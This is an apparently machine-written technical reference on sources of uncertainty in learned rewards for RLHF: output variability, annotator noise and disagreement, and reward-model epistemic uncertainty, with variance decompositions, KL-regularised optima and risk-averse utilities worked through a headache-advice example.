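# Three Sources of Uncertainty in Learned Rewards for Language-Model Training: Outputs, Annotators and the Reward Model

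## How a reward is learned from comparisons and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. They train a second model, the reward model, on a large set of such choices to give any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The score is only an estimate, and it varies for three reasons: the language model gives different answers to the same question, the people who compare answers are inconsistent and disagree with one another, and the reward model has learned from a limited number of their choices. More data reduces only some of this variation, so developers need to know its source before acting on it.

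RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three methods used after a model's initial training on internet text: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is the dominant method for preference fine-tuning, which deals with style and other qualities that no program can check.

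### From comparisons to scores

The standard recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how a team at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. The team hired 40 contractors as annotators. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, using example answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them written by the contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team had the language model produce outputs for 31,000 prompts without human labels and used reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that its outputs scored higher on the reward model.

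The language model under training, or policy, is a probability distribution over possible outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$. Suppose the prompt is "I have had a headache for three days. Should I see a doctor?" and the policy produces two answers. One advises rest, water and an ordinary painkiller. The other lists warning signs, such as fever, a stiff neck or confusion, and recommends calling a doctor today. An annotator reads both and picks one.

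To turn such picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each output has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that an annotator picks $y_1$, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks $y_1$. If 70 of every 100 annotators pick the answer with the warning signs, its reward is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, higher than the other's. Reward therefore measures how reliably people choose an output, which can differ from how much better the output is. A typing error that nearly every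 annotator notices produces a larger difference in reward than a dangerous drug interaction that only one in three would spot.

Nobody observes $r$ directly. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by adjusting its parameters $\phi$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

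where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the output that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that she rejected. With a gap of 0.85 between the two headache answers, the loss is 0.36 for an annotator who picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.20 for one who picked the other. Over many annotators who split 70 to 30, the average loss is lowest at exactly that gap. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with, as Lambert describes, a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number.

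Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward of every possible answer to the headache question doesn't change the differences between their rewards, so the predicted choices stay the same. The amount added can vary by prompt, such as 5 for the headache question and minus 2 for a request for a poem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities. Because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, no number of comparisons can determine the amount added.

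A score of 3 for a headache answer and 1 for a poem does not make the headache answer the better of the two. Two reward models can predict every choice identically and still give the same answer scores that are 5 points apart. That gap comes from an arbitrary choice of zero point and does not measure uncertainty. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier teams shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, includes a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

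### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy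 near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This follows from writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms, which turns the objective for one prompt into $-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. The free constant doesn't affect $\pi^*$ either, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels.

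Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, so developers usually approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, instead solves the optimal-policy formula for the reward, giving $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels. The policy then learns directly from the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is implicit in the use of the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so inconsistent annotators and scarce comparisons affect it as well.

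The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose the reference policy produces the two headache answers equally often and the reward gap is 0.85. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy produces them in the ratio 70 to 30, the same as the split among annotators. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so the answer that 70% of annotators preferred becomes nearly certain. The exponential also amplifies errors. If the reward model overstates the gap by 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and roughly 150 at $\beta=0.1$.

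### Where spread enters

One source of uncertainty, output variability, comes from sampling from the policy. If the policy answers the headache question a hundred times, it might advise rest in sixty answers, list warning signs in thirty-five, and recommend too high a dose of painkiller in five. These answers should receive different rewards, so the reward varies between samples even if annotators are unanimous and the reward model is perfect. The objective above uses only the average of these rewards, so two policies with the same average score and the same KL penalty count as equally good, even if one occasionally recommends the dangerous dose and the other never does.

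Labelling adds spread through annotator noise and annotator disagreement. Noise is when an annotator who sees the same pair of headache answers twice, a week apart, picks differently, perhaps because she was tired. Disagreement is a stable difference between annotators. A nurse may pick the answer with warning signs every time, while someone who finds such lists alarming picks the reassuring answer every time. The Bradley-Terry model combines both into one probability, so a 70 to 30 split could come from a hundred people who each choose one answer 70% of the time, or from seventy who always choose it and thirty who always choose the other. The split also depends on who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as fitted to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

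Fitting the reward model adds further uncertainty. Suppose the person with the headache mentions that she takes blood thinners, and the training set has many comparisons about headaches but none with that detail. The reward model still produces a score, but a second reward model, fitted to the same comparisons from a different random start, may produce a very different one. *RewardUQ* attributes this epistemic uncertainty to training on a finite dataset drawn from the very large domain of natural language. Training the policy can increase this uncertainty, because the policy moves towards outputs unlike those that annotators compared. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons, for instance, were between outputs of the earlier supervised models.

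### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and engineers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and suitable data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however well someone fits the model, given what the data record about each case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than even odds on the toss of a fair coin. Someone guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail may also give even odds, but a dictionary would settle the question (it means head). Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the same two definitions in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models.

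A single probability cannot separate the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. Averaged over the observer's beliefs, both have a one-half probability of landing heads. Similarly, a reward model that gives two headache answers equal scores may have been fitted to thousands of evenly split choices, or to no relevant ones.

Epistemic uncertainty can be divided further into approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty comes from limited data and disappears as the data grow. Model uncertainty comes from assuming the wrong family of models, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Flexible neural networks largely avoid model uncertainty in ordinary prediction tasks. It is harder to avoid in a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry assumption limits which preferences the model can represent,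 however flexible the network is. For example, if most annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices.

A well-known objection to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is that it depends on the analyst's choices. Writing about engineering risk in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, quoting them that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". In their own example, two classes of object overlap when the data record one feature but separate cleanly when the data record a second. The extra feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but adds epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs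 more data to fit. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise makes reducibility depend on what one defines as knowledge.

Whether annotator disagreement is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the dataset records. If it records only the prompt and the two outputs, the difference between the nurse and the person who dislikes alarming lists is aleatoric, and another million comparisons would only give a more exact estimate of the 70 to 30 split. If it also records who made each choice, a model can learn what each of them prefers, and the same spread becomes largely epistemic. Even a purely aleatoric split has to be estimated, and a seven to three split among ten annotators leaves a good deal of doubt about how ten thousand would split. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about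 wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their model of the randomness is itself epistemic.

The objection is correct but easy to accommodate. Anyone who calls a spread aleatoric has to state what the data record and what the model may use. Whether more comparisons would shrink the spread then has a definite answer. Usage varies between fields, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' terms with those of machine-learning researchers, notes that the latter usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the uncertainty in a model's parameters after training.

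Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue that someone who must choose now can ignore where her uncertainty comes from. They reply that people can often decline to choose, or collect more data first. Risk attitude and pessimism are different responses to spread in learned rewards. A risk attitude is a preference between gambles whose probabilities the decision-maker knows. It can be expressed by a curved utility function or by a risk measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A risk-averse developer might accept a lower average reward on the headache question in return for fewer dangerous doses, even if she knew every probability and every reward exactly. Pessimism means scoring an output below its estimated reward because the estimate may be wrong, for example by subtracting a penalty that grows with the epistemic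 uncertainty. A pessimistic developer would penalize the answer about blood thinners because the reward model had no such case to learn from, and would remove the penalty once annotators had compared enough answers of that kind.

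## Splitting the spread of a reward score into three parts

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, puts the three sources of uncertainty on one scale and makes them add up. Suppose the policy writes an output $y$ for a prompt $x$, and an annotator $a$, picked at random, gives it a score. (Annotators usually compare outputs, but a score is easier to take apart.) Write her score as

$$S = r(x,y) + \delta_a(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

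Here $r(x,y)$ is the true average reward over all annotators and all occasions on which they might judge the output. The term $\delta_a(x,y)$ is this annotator's stable deviation from that average, and $\varepsilon$ is her momentary noise. Both average to zero. Since $r$ is unknown, we replace it with a reward model $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is drawn from a posterior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to reward models that better fit the recorded comparisons. In practice, an ensemble (several reward models trained on the same task) is used in place of draws from the posterior.

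By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. Grouping the scores for one prompt by output and reward model gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(\delta_a)\big]}_{\text{annotator disagreement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y,a}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)\big]}_{\text{annotator noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{y,\theta}\big(r_\theta(x,y)\big)}_{\text{outputs and reward models}}.$$

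If half the annotators score every answer 1 point above the average and half score it 1 point below, disagreement contributes 1 to the variance. If each annotator's scores also fall half a point above or below their own usual score from one occasion to the next, noise contributes 0.25. Separating the two requires the same annotators to judge the same answers more than once.

The annotator terms are hard to see on the scale of a fitted reward. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to comparing two noisy scores, where the difference in noise has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. If annotators became twice as consistent, that variance would stay the same and the fitted gaps between rewards would double. *RewardUQ* uses this standard model, so it attributes all the aleatoric uncertainty to the annotator's choice. It treats the reward itself as a fixed number, about which a reward model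 can have only epistemic uncertainty. Some teams instead add Gaussian noise to the reward of each output, which moves the predicted preference towards 50% as the noise grows.

While the policy trains against the reward model, annotators affect the scores only through the comparisons already used to fit $\theta$. For a given prompt, the scores therefore vary only with the output and the reward model.

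### How outputs and reward models interact

Let $\bar r(x,y)$ be the average score that the plausible reward models give an output, and let $V_\theta$ be the average score that one of them gives the policy's outputs. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y,\theta}(r_\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_y(\bar r)}_{\text{output term}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(V_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(r_\theta-\bar r)\big]}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

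This follows from applying the law of total variance again, now grouping by reward model, which gives the epistemic term plus the average, over models, of each model's variance across outputs. Writing $r_\theta$ as $\bar r+(r_\theta-\bar r)$ splits this average into the output term and the interaction. The covariance between the two pieces averages to zero over models because, for each output, the models' departures from $\bar r$ average to zero. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), which studies learning from recorded decisions influenced by unrecorded factors, also applies the law a second time to obtain more than two parts.

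The interaction, a standard quantity in the analysis of variance (ANOVA), is positive when the difference between two outputs' scores varies across reward models. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) summarises the general result that if the inputs to a function vary independently, its variance is a sum of components, one for each input and each combination of inputs. Independence holds here as long as the same policy writes the outputs for every reward model, but would fail if each reward model scored the outputs of a separate policy trained against it.

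The following example and its scores were invented for this reference. A woman who takes blood thinners asks about a headache. The policy advises her to call a doctor (output A) with probability 0.9 and suggests a painkiller (output B) with probability 0.1. Two reward models are equally likely to be right.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's scores for A and B | 5 and 1 | 5 and −5 |
| Model 2's scores for A and B | −1 and −5 | −1 and 1 |
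| Variance between models, for A and for B | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |
| Output term | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Epistemic term | 9 | 5.76 |
| Interaction | 0 | 3.24 |
| Total | 10.44 | 10.44 |

In both cases A scores 2 on average and B scores −2, so the policy's average is $0.9\times2+0.1\times(-2)=1.6$ and the output term is $0.9\times0.4^2+0.1\times3.6^2=1.44$. In case 1 the policy's average is 4.6 under one model and −1.4 under the other, each 3 from 1.6, so the epistemic term is 9. In case 2 the averages are 4 and −0.8, each 2.4 from 1.6, so the epistemic term is 5.76. Subtracting the output and epistemic terms from the total leaves the interaction. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) computes the interaction of two inputs in the same way.

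In case 1, both models score A 4 points higher than B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, either one predicts that an annotator would pick A 98% of the time. In case 2, Model 1 scores A 10 points higher than B, and Model 2 scores A 2 points lower. Their predicted probabilities that an annotator would pick A are almost 100% and 12%, which average 56%.

The size of the interaction also depends on the policy. With two outputs, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the variance between models of the gap between A and B, where $p$ is the probability of A. In case 2 that is $0.09\times36=3.24$. A policy that produced A 99% of the time would cut the interaction to 0.36, even though the gap would vary just as much between models. So a small interaction can mean that the models score the outputs similarly, or that the policy rarely produces the outputs on which their scores differ.

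### Aleatoric or epistemic

Researchers who split variance into only two parts have classified the interaction differently. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, call the variance between models' average predictions epistemic, and the average variance within a model aleatoric. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses the same definitions. They count the interaction as aleatoric, so the example has 9 epistemic and 1.44 aleatoric in case 1, and 5.76 epistemic and 4.68 aleatoric in case 2.

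*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) reverses the order. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the variance between models, averaged over the possible outcomes, and aleatoric uncertainty as the variance across outcomes of the models' mean. This order counts the interaction as epistemic. The paper's outcomes are quantiles of the total reward an agent may collect. If outputs replace those quantiles, the two cases both give 9 epistemic and 1.44 aleatoric, so the split no longer separates them.

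If epistemic uncertainty means whatever uncertainty suitable data would remove, it includes the interaction, which vanishes once every plausible model gives the same scores. Clements and colleagues test their definitions similarly, by checking that all uncertainty is epistemic with no data and aleatoric with unlimited data. Depeweg and colleagues' narrower epistemic term is still the right one for a developer who has settled on a policy and wants to know how wrong the estimate of its average reward may be. In case 2, errors on A and B partly cancel in that average.

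Depeweg and colleagues also tested whether separating the parts helps in choosing new data. In three toy problems, a model picked its next training examples by either total uncertainty or the epistemic part alone, both measured by entropy instead of variance. After 150 rounds, choosing by the epistemic part gave clearly better predictions on two problems and similar ones on the third. Choosing by total uncertainty missed the informative examples where the amount of noise varied.

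The interaction also distorts a simple way of measuring output variability, which is to sample many answers to a prompt, score them with one reward model, and take the variance of the scores. In case 2 this gives 9 with Model 1 and 0.36 with Model 2. The average, 4.68, is more than three times the output term. Clements and colleagues prove that the corresponding estimate in their setting is biased, and instead use the covariance between the scores of two independently drawn models. This estimate is correct on average over many draws, but a single pair can be far off. For Models 1 and 2 in case 2 the covariance is −1.8. A variance can't be negative, so this result is a clear sign that the two models rank the outputs differently.

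They compared the two estimates on a small grid beside a cliff. A route along the edge earned 4.8 points on average, with a 5% chance that wind would knock the agent off, while a safe route always earned 4. Both risk-averse agents learned to take the safe route, but the one that used the variance from a single model took longer and fell more often.

### Error bars and choices between outputs

A developer who sees only an error bar for each output cannot tell case 1 from case 2, because in both A scores 2 give or take 3 and B scores −2 give or take 3. Subtracting the same penalty from each score leaves A ahead by 4, even in case 2, where one of the two models prefers B. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward of each output as a random variable and examines which single number should replace it in training. Any rule that computes this number from each output's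 distribution separately gives the same result in both cases, because in both A is equally likely to score 5 or −1 and B is equally likely to score 1 or −5.

Such error bars can also make a clear preference look uncertain. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals for the two outputs do not overlap. With intervals of 3 on either side, A's interval runs from −1 to 5 and B's from −5 to 1. These overlap, so the rule would mark the pair as unconfident in both cases, even though the models in case 1 agree completely about the gap.

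The joint distribution, which describes how the errors on A and B move together, is missing. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions, not just accurate predictions for each input separately. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates this with two coins that have the same predicted chance of heads on one flip but different predictions for two flips in a row. It also reports clear differences between several methods scored on joint predictions of ten labels.

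For two outputs, the variance of the gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(r_\theta(A)-r_\theta(B)\big)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(r_\theta(A)\big)+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(r_\theta(B)\big)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(r_\theta(A),r_\theta(B)\big).$$

The covariance is 9 in case 1 and −9 in case 2, so the variance of the gap is 0 in case 1 and 36 in case 2. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) assumes that reward errors are independent across outputs. That sets the covariance to zero and would give a variance of 18 in both cases, which is too high for case 1 and too low for case 2.

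Errors in real ensembles appear to be far from independent. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, allow them to be correlated, and report measurements from ten reward models trained under identical conditions on the same data. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs an accepted with a rejected answer to each prompt, and scored answers on a scale from 1 to 20. These are the average variances between the ten models:

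| Type of prompt | Score of the accepted answer | Gap between accepted and rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the scores of rejected answers varied as much as those of accepted ones and the errors were independent, the gap would have about twice the variance of a single score, or 8.4 for chat and 9.4 for reasoning. The measured variances are much lower, so most of the spread is common to both answers. Reasoning prompts come close to case 1. On chat prompts, the size of the gap still differs meaningfully between models, but the models may rank the answers the same way, since gaps of 3 and 6 points favour the same answer.

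Ten models trained on the same data may still not capture all of the epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) splits this uncertainty into variation from the particular data collected and variation from the training procedure, such as random starting points. The ten models differ only because of the training procedure, so they could all give nearly the same gap even if a new set of comparisons would change it.

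The spread that both answers share may be meaningless. In case 1, Model 2 scores every output exactly 6 points lower than Model 1, so the whole epistemic term of 9 could come from the arbitrary zero point of each model's scores. The 5.76 in case 2 could have the same source, because adding 4.8 to both of Model 2's scores would reduce it to zero without changing the output term or the interaction. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, points out that differing constants also make the minimum or median score across models meaningless unless developers centre the scores first.

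Even a real shared shift does not change the optimal policy, but it matters if a developer uses the score on its own, for instance to withhold every answer below a fixed threshold. The reward model then needs training data that determine the absolute level of the scores, such as the toxicity ratings of single answers that *Helping or Herding?* mentions as an alternative to comparisons.

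## Variability of the policy's outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random. Because the draws are random, the same policy can answer the headache question differently each time.

Developers can narrow or widen this spread through the temperature $T$, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always writes the most likely token.

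The KL penalty also keeps outputs varied. Anything the reference policy might write stays possible under the optimal policy, because the exponential factor is never zero. Suppose the reference policy answers the headache question by listing warning signs 50% of the time (reward 2), advising rest 40% of the time (reward 1), and recommending too high a dose of painkiller 10% of the time (reward −4). The rewards have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3. Training at $\beta=1$ cuts the variance to 0.19, and training at $\beta=0.1$ cuts it almost to zero, because the policy then lists warning signs more than 99.99% of the time.

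More preference labels would not reduce the spread in rewards unless developers used them to change the policy. If another 100,000 annotators compared the three answers, developers would know the rewards more precisely, but the reference policy would still recommend the overdose one time in ten. The measured spread might even grow if the annotators judged the overdose to be worse than the reward model's score implied.

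Measuring output variability requires more samples from the policy but no annotators. However, rare outputs are easy to miss. A batch of 64 samples has a slightly less than even chance of including an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that RLHF normally samples from the policy itself, so it may rarely sample the policy's worst outputs, while DPO may not generalise to bad outputs that are missing from its comparisons. The paper proposes learning a second sampler that targets low-reward outputs, which gives the policy more training on rare failures.

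### Variance penalties, concave utilities and CVaR

A developer who cares about the spread of rewards as well as their average can subtract a variance penalty, maximising $\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the reference policy in the example scores $1-1.5=-0.5$. However, this also penalises variation from rewards above the average. If the reward for the answer with warning signs rose from 2 to 6, the average would rise to 3 and the variance to 11, so the score would fall to −2.5 even though no answer had become worse.

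A concave utility avoids this. The developer maximises the average of $u(r)$, where $u$ always increases but does so more slowly at higher rewards. One example is the log-sigmoid utility,

$$u(r)=\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is close to a straight line far below the reference reward $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and nearly flat far above it. With $r_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$, an improvement from −4 to −3 adds 0.97 to the utility, while an improvement from 1 to 2 adds only 0.19.

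CVaR looks only at the worst fraction of outputs, whose size is the risk level $\alpha$. For the reference policy, the worst tenth consists entirely of overdoses, so the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is −4. The worst fifth is half overdoses and half advice to rest, which gives −1.5. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

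$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-r)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad (z)_+=\max(z,0).$$

The variable $\eta$ is a threshold. Raising it by a small amount adds that amount to the first term but increases the shortfall of every output below the threshold. The two effects balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of outputs falls below $\eta$, so the best threshold is the reward that separates the worst $\alpha$ from the rest. In the example with $\alpha=0.2$, the best threshold is 1. Only the overdose falls below it, by 5 points, and it has probability 0.1, so the CVaR is $1-5\times0.1/0.2=-1.5$, as before.

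For any fixed threshold, the expression in braces is the average of a concave utility that is flat above $\eta$ and has slope $1/\alpha$ below it. CVaR therefore resembles the log-sigmoid utility, except that it has a sharp corner instead of a smooth bend, and the corner moves as the policy changes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes this slope as a reweighting, in which outputs in the tail count up to $1/\alpha$ times as much as usual. Errors in their rewards also count more. If the reward model overrates every output in the worst tenth by half a point, the average reward is too high by 0.05 and the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ by 0.5.

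### When curvature changes the best policy

Suppose that every output has a fixed, known reward and that there is no KL penalty. The average utility of a policy is then a weighted average of $u(r)$ over outputs, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the best policy always gives the output with the highest reward. This holds for every increasing utility, so a developer who fears overdoses would want the same policy as one who doesn't mind them. It also holds for CVaR and the variance penalty, because a policy that always lists the warning signs has a variance of 0 and a CVaR of 2 at every $\alpha$, and no policy can do better.

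So curvature matters only when something stops the policy from always giving its best output. The KL penalty does this, and so does a need for diversity, since nobody wants a story-writing tool that returns the same story every time. In practice, a network may also be too small, or its training too short, to find the best output for each prompt. (If the reward of a single output is itself uncertain, curvature can change which output is best, but that is a response to epistemic uncertainty and not to output variability.)

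With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(u/\beta)$. The table shows this policy for the three headache answers, both when $u$ is the raw reward and when it is the log-sigmoid utility with $r_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$.

| Utility | $\beta$ | KL from reference | Warning signs | Rest | Overdose | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0.205 | 77.2% | 22.7% | 0.04% | 1.77 |
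| Log-sigmoid | 1 | 0.098 | 59.9% | 39.8% | 0.24% | 1.59 |
| Raw reward | 2.22 | 0.098 | 65.6% | 33.5% | 0.88% | 1.61 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.189 | 0.205 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 0.00000002% | 1.77 |

At $\beta=1$, the log-sigmoid utility, which is meant to be cautious, produces six times as many overdoses as the raw reward. It shrinks the gap between the best answer and the overdose from 6 points to 3.9, while the penalty for leaving the reference policy stays the same. The policy therefore moves less than half as far as it does under the raw reward from the reference policy, which recommends an overdose 10% of the time.

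At equal KL, rather than equal $\beta$, the comparison reverses. With a KL of 0.098, the log-sigmoid cuts overdoses from 0.88% to 0.24%. With a KL of 0.205, it cuts them from about 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10 billion, and the average reward is the same to two decimal places. The log-sigmoid shrinks the gap between the two acceptable answers much more than their distance from the overdose, so the policy uses more of its allowed KL to avoid the overdose.

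Ordinary RLHF optimises the raw reward, so by definition it achieves the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence from the reference policy. If a risk-averse method gets a higher average, either its policy moved further from the reference policy or the ordinary run had not finished optimising.

### Where the log-sigmoid transform came from

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid utility from a goal that doesn't involve risk. They wanted the policy to match the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the output being good. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. It is the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta=1$ if the utility is $\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Wang and colleagues call an output good if an annotator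 would prefer it to a chosen reference output for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the utility is $\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Other values of $\beta$ raise $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ to the power $1/\beta$ in the optimal policy.

Their other argument is about diminishing utility. Suppose one answer beats the reference output 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw rewards at $\beta=1$ makes the policy favour the second answer ten times more strongly than the reference policy did. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. If the reference output is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers. Wang and colleagues add that a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably. This is a separate reason for caution, because it comes from errors in the reward model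 and would disappear if the rewards were known.

Developers need to subtract $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reward of a reference output for the same prompt, because a curved utility depends on the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards. Without this subtraction, adding 5 to the reward of every headache answer would push the two acceptable answers far onto the flat part of the curve. Subtracting $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels the added 5 because the reference output's reward rises by the same amount.

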